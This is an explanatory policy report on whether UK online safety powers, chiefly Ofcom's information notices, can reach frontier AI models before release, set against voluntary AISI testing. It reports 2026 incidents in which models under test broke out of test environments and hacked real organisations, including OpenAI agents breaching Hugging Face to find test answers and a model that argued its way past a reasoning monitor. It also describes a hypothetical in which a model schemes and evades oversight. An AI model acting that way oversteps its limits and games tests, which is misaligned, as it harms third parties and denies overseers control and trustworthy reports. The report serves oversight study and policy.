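# Monitoring AI Services After Release and Testing AI Models Before It: Can Online Safety Powers Cover Frontier Risk?

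## Two kinds of oversight and the stages of a model's life

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The best known are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models. Two kinds of public body oversee these models. Online safety regulators enforce laws such as the UK Online Safety Act and the European Union's Digital Services Act, which require providers of online services to manage illegal or harmful content. Testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), examine the models themselves for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and try to do so before release.

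A regulator can fine a company, but its powers mostly apply to services that people already use. AISI can examine a model before release, but only if the developer agrees. Some of the gravest risks may arise before release, while the model is being trained or used inside the company that built it. In 2026, the British Parliament began discussing whether regulators' existing powers to demand information cover this period or whether a new law is needed.

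### From training to release

One real model shows the stages well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, records how the company trained it, tested it and decided who could have it. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety tests.)

In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text, in this case a mix of public web pages, other datasets and material that other models had generated. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that behaves more or less as the company wants. During training, Anthropic saved "snapshots" of the model and kept different versions of it, including a "helpful only" version with no safeguards, which its researchers used in some of their risk analyses. A regulator asking about "the model" at this stage would therefore have to say which snapshot or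 version it meant. Outsiders see very little of this process. Contract workers rate answers and probe for weaknesses, and website operators can tell when Anthropic's crawler has collected their pages, but neither group learns much about what the finished model will be able to do.

Testing overlaps with training and continues after it. Most of it happens in-house, but Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for cyber risks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Access for an outside tester or regulator before release is called pre-deployment access.

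Internal deployment, the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it, can begin well before the public hears of the model. Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, and Anthropic held a 24-hour review before letting staff use it widely, the first time it had done this for a model. The review was meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems. The model passed, and an early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology points out in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after that, during internal use that Anthropic was monitoring.

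A model can help shape its successor before anyone outside the company has used it. In November 2026, AISI wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models", and that there was evidence of this speeding up development. Burnham read the passage to MPs, and the committee chair Liam Byrne published the exchange (*Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

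A model is released when it first becomes available to anyone outside the company other than testers, even if access is restricted. Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and offered it only to partner organisations that maintain important software, on terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. After release, users complain, publish what they find and sometimes cause incidents, so outsiders now have something to observe. The developer usually keeps changing the product too, by adding safeguards or tools or by replacing the underlying model with a new version. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its parameters, the developer cannot recall the old version when it publishes a new one.

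### What each body oversees

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act. The Act imposes duties on three kinds of regulated service: those that let users share material with one another, those that search more than one website or database, and those that publish pornography. A chatbot can be a regulated service, but Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that one falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites when it answers, and it cannot produce pornography.

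All of these tests concern what a service lets its users do, not how capable the underlying model is. A chatbot running on the most powerful model in the world may therefore not be covered, even though a modest search tool is. The chatbot may become covered as soon as its provider adds web search, although the model has not changed.

The European Commission has a similar role under the Digital Services Act, directly supervising the largest platforms and search engines. Australia's eSafety Commissioner enforces the country's own Online Safety Act. All three bodies can issue information notices, which are legally binding demands for information backed by penalties.

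AISI does a different job, evaluating models both before and after deployment. The British government set it up in November 2023, and the OECD describes it as the world's first government-backed AI safety body, with later counterparts in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. To evaluate models before deployment, it relies on agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* lists.

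Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its tests before deployment, but say it has no legal power to make a company share a model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that "AISI is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to models before release.

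### The evidence of February 2026

Two hearings in Parliament showed the timing problem. On 4 February the Joint Committee on Human Rights heard evidence for *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026) from Ofcom, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. These are three of at least 13 UK regulators with some remit over AI, none of which is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

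Andrew Breeze, Ofcom's director for online safety technology policy, told the committee that Ofcom's powers over AI were "really at the deployment and use-case level", and only in the sectors Parliament had given it. Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI with medicines, which do both great good and great damage. She said no developed country would leave medicines without a specific regulator, and asked whether it was right that none of the three regulators could approve or refuse a new AI product in advance.

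Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, said it had no prior approval regime, and William Malcolm of the ICO said the same of his organisation. Organisations must consult the ICO about high-risk uses of personal data, but it has "no veto as such". The transcript records no answer from Breeze, though his earlier description of Ofcom's powers strongly suggests that he would also have said no.

Malcolm's evidence shows that some British regulation applies well before a model's launch. Data protection law applies wherever someone processes personal data, so the ICO's remit starts with model training. But that remit covers how a developer handles personal data, which is mostly a separate matter from whether a model can break into a power company's network. Malcolm accepted that there were "open questions around foundation models", the large general-purpose models on which other products rest.

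Three weeks later Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights for *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Chakrabarti asked him which regulators could block a system if they found serious risks before deployment. Narayan gave one example, the conditions that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 places on automated decision-making. In most other areas, he said, regulators assess compliance "post release". He thought AI was more like the internet than medicine, and he defended the arrangement as a combination in which regulators enforce the law after the event (ex post) and AISI provides understanding before it (ex ante). AISI also talks to Ofcom, so it can pass on some of what it learns.

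This answer is coherent, but half of it depends on companies continuing to agree to testing before release. Narayan told the committee that AISI's access to models before deployment was "unparalleled globally" and that he saw no reason to change its design, though he would keep the matter under review. Seven months later, Anthropic and OpenAI launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, reportedly without giving AISI its usual early access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that the White House had asked both companies to withhold the models from AISI until American authorities had examined them. Neither company had confirmed this to Kelly when the article was published. If the reports are right, AISI's access before release depends on the consent of the US government as well as that of the developers.

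The British position has shifted since February. In August Narayan still defended voluntary testing but would not rule out putting it on a statutory footing, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In a letter to Byrne of 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote of keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October the government tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms.

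### An eight-week example

In a hypothetical case, a developer finishes training a frontier model in week 0. Its staff start using the model for real work in week 1, and the developer releases it to the public as a chatbot in week 8.

| Time | Stage | Online safety regulator | Voluntary testing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to week 0 | Training | No public service runs on the model | Sees the model only if the developer agrees |
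| Weeks 1 to 8 | Internal deployment | Still no public service runs on the model | Sees the model only if the developer agrees |
| From week 8 | Release and later updates | Powers apply if the chatbot fits the law's definitions | Can use the public version like anyone else; needs agreement for more |

The regulator's column is a little too simple. Most large developers already run a public service during those first eight weeks, such as an older chatbot with web search, and the regulator may be able to send the company an information notice about that service. How much the regulator could ask about the new model in that notice depends on the exact wording of the power.

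Seven weeks of internal use is a reasonable assumption. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February and announced it exactly six weeks later, on 7 April. Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, give the interval as "at least six weeks" and say that frontier companies generally use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. They also note that outsiders can see little of that use.

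The real case differed from the invented one in two ways that matter for the law. Anthropic's staff began by using an early version of the model, so there was no single "week 0" when a finished model passed from training into use. The model also never went on general release; only selected partners got it. A company could even keep a model entirely to itself and use it for years to write code and run research. A law that takes effect at release would never apply to that model.

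### Adapt the powers or replace them

One view is that Britain already has most of what it needs. A power to demand information could also apply to companies that don't run a public service. Parliament tied Ofcom's powers to services because it was trying to solve a problem with services, and it could tie them to something else. The ICO's remit can already begin when a model is trained, and the ICO is gaining powers to compel witnesses and to require technical reports from third parties at the company's expense. Breeze says Ofcom oversees about 150,000 services and employs around 100 technology experts and 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. A new agency would have to compete for the same people and might spend its first years finding them while models kept improving. Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the first step should be to fund the existing regulators properly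 and help them work together.

The opposing view is that changing the trigger alone would not work, because the rest of an online safety law depends on it. The Act's duties concern users and the content they meet, and in week 3 the model has no public users and no public content. An information notice can obtain only what the company already knows. Finding out what a model can do requires access to it, and the finding is of limited use to a regulator that cannot delay a launch. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, has called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when it identifies harm, as MLex reported in *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.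 The ten gaps it identified include access to models, controls on internal deployment and the power to halt a deployment. On this view, if Ofcom's powers were extended back to week 1 and nothing else changed, Ofcom would have to rely on the company's own account of a model that no outsider had the right to test.

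## Risks that arise before a model is released

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, made an early case for overseeing models before release in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). It contrasted these models with cars and children's toys, which manufacturers test before sale because the danger falls mainly on the customer. A powerful model can harm people who never use it, even while only its developer has it. METR wanted companies to keep testing before release, but also to look for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and to tell the public how they manage unreleased models.

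METR had mostly arguments to go on. Eighteen months later there were incidents, and they bear out part of what it feared.

### How harm can start without a public service

Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the developer's safeguards. METR pointed out that this risk is hard to undo. A company that stops using a model must still guard the weights for as long as it keeps them. If a thief copied the weights in week 3 of the eight-week example, the developer's older chatbot would keep working as usual, and a regulator monitoring it would see no sign of the theft. The first outside sign would probably be an attack by someone using the stolen copy, perhaps months later, and the victim might be unable to tell which model was used.

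The 2026 incidents described here include no theft of a frontier model's weights, but they do include a case of unauthorised access. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, and had used it regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity purposes. Bloomberg published its story two weeks after the announcement.

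Insiders can misuse a model without stealing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of an employee who can edit a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every request, and could tell it always to act in the employee's own interest. A company might open its best model to all staff, to a few teams or only to its leadership, and the smaller the group, the fewer colleagues there are to notice misuse. Outsiders would not find out unless one of those colleagues spoke up. None of the 2026 incidents below involves insider misuse, which may mean that it is rare or that nobody has reported it.

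A model can also go beyond its authorised limits while its developer is training or testing it, and may damage systems outside the company. The victim may detect the intrusion and see the damage without knowing that a model in another company's test is responsible. A regulator looking at the developer's public service would again find it working normally.

AI-driven research is harder to spot because it may involve no victim and no single event. If a model speeds up work on its successor, outsiders may find out only when a much stronger model appears. Stix and colleagues offer a rough calculation. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, and an internal model raises that factor to 9. Because 9^0.5 = 3, the company would make a year's progress in six months. This is a cautious reading of "tripling" the rate of progress. If the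 company did three years' work in one, the yearly factor would be 27, and a year's progress would take only four months. The resulting model could then take over the research and speed it up again.

Even outside specialists who review this work depend on what the company shares. METR said in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that some of Anthropic's evidence on automated research was not public, though METR had seen part of it through other collaborations.

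### Internal use and public use

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how internal use differs from public use. A public chatbot has content filters, limits on what it can do, and training to refuse harmful requests. Staff may use a version without these safeguards, partly because refusals get in the way of research and partly because a company trusts its employees more than anonymous customers. The internal version may also have permissions that no customer would get, such as permission to read the company's private code, change experimental code, start training runs and direct other models.

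Once a model is public, users, researchers, journalists and competitors examine it whether or not the developer cooperates. Outsiders cannot examine a model that is used only inside the company, so most of what they know about it is what the company decides to tell them.

Staff can also keep changing an internal model by retraining it on the company's code, connecting it to new tools or splitting it into several variants. There is no launch date at which they would naturally stop and check it. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. Each change looks minor, but by March the system may be quite different from the one the company assessed.

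Stix and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that there was no public evidence of what permissions internal models had, but they thought two scenarios were serious enough to plan for.

In the first scenario, a company gives a model the broad task of improving AI research. The model does well, so the company gives it more computing power and less supervision. It then runs into obstacles, such as slow ethics reviews or people who want to change its instructions, and finds ways round them. Because training rewards the good results, it also rewards the evasion. Eventually the model routinely seeks resources and avoids oversight while appearing to behave as its developers want, which researchers call scheming. By the time anyone notices, the model may have tampered with the company's monitoring or with the training of its successors.

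In the second scenario, the model follows instructions, and the danger comes from the people who control it. A company, or a few individuals within it, automates research and pulls far ahead of everyone else. Governments and the public can't see this happening, so they can't prepare for it or limit it. Stix and colleagues worry that such a concentration of power could disrupt democratic institutions.

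Both scenarios are hypothetical, and the first requires a long chain of events in which the model consistently hides its aims from people who are looking for them. When Stix and colleagues wrote, researchers had seen only incompetent scheming, in controlled settings. The incidents of 2026 are much better evidence for the earlier events in the chain than for the later ones.

### The incidents of 2026

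In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that models being tested had acted against systems belonging to real people or companies. The best-documented cases follow.

| Who was testing | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Hugging Face, in mid-July; OpenAI's security team also noticed | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
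| Anthropic (three incidents) | April onwards | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic (a fourth) | January | Anthropic, in August | 9 September |
| AISI | 25–28 July | AISI, 28 July | 4 August |

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was the first to publicly disclose the break-in at the company. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, described it as one of the first documented cyberattacks driven by an AI agent.

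The next day OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. It had been testing how well they could hack, with some safeguards deliberately reduced. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. OpenAI said that its security team had also discovered the activity, but Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack when the two companies made contact.

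Two models took part. The one that did most of the work was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a law that applies only once a model is released would not have covered it.

The warning signs began earlier than the first announcements suggested. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. A security tool had raised an alert on 27 June, 60 days before the public heard of it, and on-call staff investigated and decided to let the test continue. About a month before the alert, an internal team had already seen agents using the internet without permission. The agents went on to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and download four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Part of that intrusion took place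 on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

OpenAI also found that its training may have encouraged this behaviour. During one training run, agents whose tools were missing or broken increasingly looked for weaknesses in their surroundings instead, and were sometimes rewarded for it. Apollo's first scenario includes a similar step, in which training rewards evasion, but the rest of the scenario differs because, on OpenAI's account, these agents were trying to pass a test.

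OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a testing partner's environment had left them connected. In the most damaging incident, the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model put malicious software on a public repository, and 15 outside systems ran it in the hour or so that it was available. In the third, the model stopped once it worked out that its target was real. The first two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

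The review missed a fourth incident. Anthropic found it in August while preparing records for METR, which has since agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. By 9 September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away good evidence that the systems were real. It judged their behaviour misaligned and said it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It did not find that the models had tried to hide evidence or had pursued any goal beyond the assigned task. But its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe.

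An oversight system that relies on asking companies questions can get wrong information even when the companies answer honestly. If a regulator had sent Anthropic an information notice on 30 July, Anthropic could have replied honestly but given the wrong number of incidents and an explanation that it largely withdrew six weeks later.

Better monitoring should catch more of these cases early, and Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably do. But another new set of monitors it tried, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the malicious software incident. The model had argued that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this.

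A public body that gains the right to test powerful models also becomes responsible for containing them. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that agents in one of its tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Cyber Daily reports 19 such actions, in 10 of 122 runs. AISI began investigating within an hour of finding out. According to its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and caused no known harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that, unlike in Anthropic's own cases, AISI had deliberately given the model, Claude Mythos 5, internet access.

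Axios adds that Meta reported its models hacking real systems during pre-release testing. Google later confirmed a similar case, which the Indian Express covered in September under the headline *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

In August, after the July breach, OpenAI was still holding back some work, including the release of its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices. Then another research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI gives this account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), and says that frontier training now runs without live internet access. The pause did not apply to products already on sale, so a regulator monitoring ChatGPT would have had no reason to notice it.

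### Who had to be told

OpenAI's and Anthropic's July announcements describe how the companies contacted the organisations their models had attacked. Neither mentions telling a regulator.

It is not clear that any British regulator was entitled to be told about the incidents as AI incidents. In a letter of 4 September (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to events like the Hugging Face breach and whether he thought them adequate. She also asked whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

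Some newer laws elsewhere require developers to report incidents, although they leave gaps in their coverage of internal use. Kwon and Casper report that California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It is less clear whether a break-in that injured nobody counts as a critical safety incident. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to cover this case better, since companies that sign it must report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they never release the model.

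A reporting deadline is of little use, however, when the company doesn't know an incident has happened. California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January, but the company didn't find it until August, so it could have met the deadline and still reported the incident seven months after it happened.

American state authorities have used their general investigative powers. In August the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. Both steps came more than a month after the break-in and were possible because Hugging Face and OpenAI had already disclosed it.

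The harm in all these cases was limited. Models took credentials, data and code, and several organisations had to clean up their systems, but no one reported any deaths, injuries or damage to essential services. The incidents don't show that an unreleased model can cause a catastrophe, but they do show that a model can harm people outside the company before its release, or even when no release is planned, as with OpenAI's prototype.

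The frequency of such incidents is harder to establish because nearly everything the public knows comes from the organisations that were running the tests. They deserve credit for disclosing what they found, particularly Anthropic, which published findings that its victims had missed and that it might have kept quiet about. But Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts only because of OpenAI's announcement, which came after Hugging Face had caught the intruder. If Hugging Face's security had been weaker, the other discoveries might have come much later. A developer that has reported no incidents may have had none, or may not have searched thoroughly enough to find them.

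Outside experts face the same difficulty. In March METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. A reviewer looking at a model in week 3 does not have that evidence. METR also could not have known in March that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during a test in January, because Anthropic did not know either.

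## What online safety regulators can demand, and from whom

METR could review only what Anthropic agreed to show it, whereas Ofcom can compel a company to answer. The *Online Safety Act 2023* also lets Ofcom demand more than existing records. For example, it can make a company run a new test and, in some cases, let an official watch. But most of these powers bind only companies that provide or support an online service, and Ofcom can't use any of them outside its online safety work. Both limits are a problem in week 3 of the eight-week example, when the new model isn't yet part of any service.

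### Information notices

The most flexible power is in section 100 of the Act. Ofcom can send an information notice demanding any information it needs to exercise its online safety functions, or to decide whether to exercise them. Those functions, set by Parliament, include checking that companies meet their duties, writing codes of practice and carrying out research. The notice must describe the information, explain why Ofcom needs it and set a deadline. It can also require regular updates. The recipient may withhold legally privileged material, such as advice from its lawyers, but section 100 has no exemption for trade secrets.

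Ofcom usually sends the company a draft notice before the final one. Under Ofcom's non-binding *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025), the company gets "an appropriate period of time" to comment on the draft's questions and timetable. Ofcom can skip the draft if the request is simple, or if it is investigating a company and fears that someone might destroy documents.

A notice can also require a company to "obtain or generate" information it doesn't yet have. Ofcom takes this to include running tests. It acknowledges that the Act does not explicitly grant a power to require tests, but infers one from a later subsection that mentions a test or demonstration "of a kind required by a notice". The inference seems sound, since those words would have little purpose if Ofcom could not require tests.

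If Ofcom wanted to know how reliably a chatbot refuses to produce terrorist material, it would set the terms of a test, usually after discussing them with the company. It might supply its own test data or ask the company to assemble some from its service using Ofcom's criteria. The company's staff would run the test and report the results, in most cases as totals, averages or percentages. Ofcom does not expect to demand open-ended or continuous testing, though it might ask for a repeat after the company says it has fixed a problem.

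Ofcom wants these tests to run, where possible, in a test environment, which is a set of servers that a company sets aside for trying out software. It would use the live service only in exceptional cases, because a test there might slow the service down for users. Companies also use test environments to try out versions they have not launched, so the practical steps in Ofcom's procedure would need little change to cover an unreleased model.

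Section 100(3) lets an authorised official watch a system operate, or a test produce results, in real time. Ofcom must give at least seven days' notice and thinks screen sharing on a video call will generally be enough. The company's employees operate the system throughout, so an official who saw a worrying answer could suggest a follow-up question but could not type it in. Ofcom expects to save this power for more serious or complex cases. It can use the power even if the company has no premises in the UK, which matters because most leading developers are based in the United States.

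So Ofcom does not have to wait for something to go wrong and then ask for the paperwork. It can require results that did not exist when the notice arrived, and further reports for months afterwards. (A separate power, in section 101, covers investigations into the deaths of children.)

### Reports, interviews and inspections

Section 104 lets Ofcom get a report from an outside expert, whom the Act calls a "skilled person". Either Ofcom appoints the expert or the company appoints one whom Ofcom has nominated or approved, and the company pays in both cases. The expert can look into a possible breach or assess the risk of a future one, but Ofcom can order a report on future risk only if it thinks the company may be at risk of breaking a duty listed in section 104. Those duties include assessing risks, dealing with illegal content, protecting children and handling complaints, but none concerns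 a model's general abilities.

The duty to help the expert extends beyond the company to its current and former staff, suppliers whose services relate to the subject of the report, and other providers of internet services. If a social network had built its chatbot on another company's model, the expert could require reasonable help from the developer of that model. This is one of the few ways a review of a service could reach the company that trained the underlying model.

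Ofcom can require people to attend an interview and answer questions under section 106 only when it is investigating a possible breach by the provider of a regulated service. It can interview the provider's current executives and employees, and former ones about the period when they worked there.

Schedule 12 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* allows Ofcom officials, after seven days' notice, to enter a building that they believe a provider uses to run a regulated service, inspect documents and equipment, and watch a test on site. A full audit requires 28 days' notice, and Ofcom can charge the provider for it. If Ofcom served an audit notice at the start of week 3, the audit could not begin until week 7, a week before the launch.

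Officials who want to search a building or seize equipment need a warrant. To issue one, a magistrate must be satisfied that there are reasonable grounds to suspect a breach and that one of several further conditions applies, such as an earlier refusal to let Ofcom in.

All these powers of entry apply only to premises in the UK, but under a warrant, officials can demand electronic files that are accessible from the building, wherever the company stores them. If a developer trains its models in California but staff in its London office can open the test results for a new model, a search of that office might produce them, provided that the results were relevant to the suspected breach.

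### Penalties

A service provider that ignores an information notice commits a crime and can be fined. Someone who knowingly or recklessly gives false information, destroys documents to keep them from Ofcom, or encrypts them so that Ofcom can't understand them can be imprisoned for up to two years. Ofcom can also require the company to name a senior manager who should be able to ensure that it complies. If the company commits one of these offences and the manager failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it, the manager commits an offence too. Lying in a section 106 interview is punishable only by a fine.

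The offence of giving false information would not cover every wrong answer. For example, Anthropic later corrected its July account of its security incidents. If it had given that account in reply to a notice, it might have breached its duty to be accurate "in all material respects" without committing this offence, unless a court thought it had been reckless.

Ofcom can also fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). It can ask a court to make other companies withdraw their services from an offender or block access to it, according to Woodhouse's House of Commons Library briefing, *The Online Safety Act* (2026). Such an order could cut a developer off from its British customers, but it would not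 stop the developer's own staff from using an unreleased model.

### Who has to answer

Section 100(5) of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lists six groups that Ofcom can send a notice to. Ofcom's power to watch remotely applies to four of them, and the criminal offences clearly apply to only two.

| Who can receive a notice | Must they allow remote viewing? | Is it an offence to ignore the notice? |
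|---|---|---|
| (a) Providers of user-to-user or search services | Yes | Yes |
| (b) Providers of services that publish regulated pornographic content | Yes | Yes |
| (c) Providers of ancillary services, which help a regulated service to operate | Yes | No |
| (d) Providers of access facilities, such as app stores | Yes | No |
| (e) Anyone who was in groups (a) to (d) at the time in question | No | Probably not |
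| (f) Anyone else who appears to have the information, or to be able to obtain or generate it | No | No |

Group (f) is very wide. It could include a frontier developer with no public product, a cloud company that rents out computing power, or an outside tester such as METR. These recipients have a legal duty to answer, and Ofcom warns that it may take enforcement action against anyone who doesn't. But under section 109(7), the criminal offences apply only when the notice is about a service and Ofcom sent it to that service's provider.

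Some AI developers may belong in group (c) instead. An ancillary service facilitates a regulated service, directly or indirectly, or displays or promotes its content. Ofcom's examples include advertising networks and money transfer services, but not AI developers. However, a company whose model writes a chatbot's answers does more to keep that chatbot running than an advertising network does. If a court agreed that such a company provides an ancillary service, Ofcom could require it to demonstrate the model that the chatbot uses. This power would not automatically cover a newer model that the developer had not yet supplied to anyone.

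Ofcom can demand only information it needs for its online safety functions, whoever receives the notice. The Act lists 14 purposes as examples, most of which concern the duties of regulated services. The broadest is carrying out research "in relation to online safety matters". Ofcom could use that purpose to study how well chatbots in general resist requests for illegal material. Ofcom would find it much harder to use that purpose to find out whether a model can break into a power company's network, since that has little to do with what people encounter on an online service.

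The demand must also be proportionate to the use Ofcom will make of the information. Ofcom says it will consider the cost to the company, its own ability to process the answer, and whether it could get the same information elsewhere or voluntarily. A developer that had already let AISI test its model could argue that Ofcom should ask AISI. Ofcom could reasonably reply that when it bases a decision on volunteered information, it generally uses its formal powers to confirm that the information is accurate and complete.

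### Chatbots that the Act does not cover

Some chatbots that answer only from their underlying model fall outside the Act. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) attributes this gap to "certain technicalities" in how such services work. Two chatbots that pose much the same risk may therefore have different legal duties. Because of this gap, Ofcom decided in February 2026 not to investigate xAI over its standalone Grok app, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow.

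Ministers sought a power to close the gap through the Crime and Policing Bill, which became law on 29 April 2026. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* took effect the same day and added section 216A to the Online Safety Act. Section 216A lets the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, make regulations extending the Online Safety Act to "AI services", meaning any internet service that can generate AI content. The regulations can also give Ofcom the same information and enforcement powers over these services as it has over other regulated services.

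No regulations exist yet. On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation that runs until 26 January 2027, and it plans to put regulations before Parliament later in 2027. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers are asking how, not whether, to close the gap, and propose a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport says the consultation also covers generators of images, video and audio, and tools that act on a user's behalf. According to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026), the proposals apply to "user-facing" services. If so, a model that only its developer's staff can use would still not be covered.

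Ministers can use section 216A only to reduce harm to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences". Woodhouse lists terrorism, child sexual abuse, and drugs and weapons offences among these. They partly overlap with frontier risk, since a chatbot that helped someone plan a terrorist attack would clearly be relevant. But computer hacking was not a priority offence when Parliament passed the Online Safety Act, and most of the incidents of 2026 were computer break-ins.

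Regulations that cover services based abroad must also include a test of whether a service has links with the UK. According to the *Delegated powers memorandum*, people in the UK must be able to use the service, and there must be reasonable grounds to think it poses a material risk of significant harm to them. A model that only staff in California can use would fail the first condition.

The new power could still have some effect before launch. Regulations can impose duties on how companies design AI services, as far as the design relates to illegal content. Ofcom might then need to ask how a company built and tested a chatbot before releasing it. But its questions would cover only certain kinds of harm, and only services that the company already ran or was about to launch.

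### A notice in week 3

Two hypothetical companies illustrate the scope of section 100. Company A runs an older chatbot that searches the web, and plans to upgrade it with a new frontier model in week 8. Company B is training a similar model but neither runs nor supplies a regulated service. In week 3, Ofcom asks both companies for the results of tests they have already run on their new models. It also asks them to run a new test with Ofcom's prompts and to let an official watch.

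Ofcom can send a notice to both Company A and Company B. Company A is in group (a) because it provides a search service. Company B is in group (f) as long as it appears to have the information. A company can receive a notice even if it has no public service.

Company A must assess the risks before it makes a significant change to its chatbot, so Ofcom has a good reason to ask whether the new model will produce illegal content for users. It has a much weaker reason to ask whether the model can hack into other companies' systems. Ofcom would find it even harder to justify questions about the research prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

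Company B has no duties for Ofcom to enforce, so Ofcom would need another purpose for its notice, such as research or preparing a code of practice. It would have to explain in the notice how one company's unreleased model relates to online safety, and show that the burden on Company B was proportionate. A short questionnaire sent to every large developer would probably be easier to defend than a demand for one company's confidential test results.

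Section 100(1) restricts the purposes for which Ofcom can demand information, but not the products that the information can be about. If Ofcom has a valid purpose, it can ask for existing test results for an unreleased model. Because the model may change from week to week, Ofcom could ask for the results on the current version, with updates at set intervals until launch.

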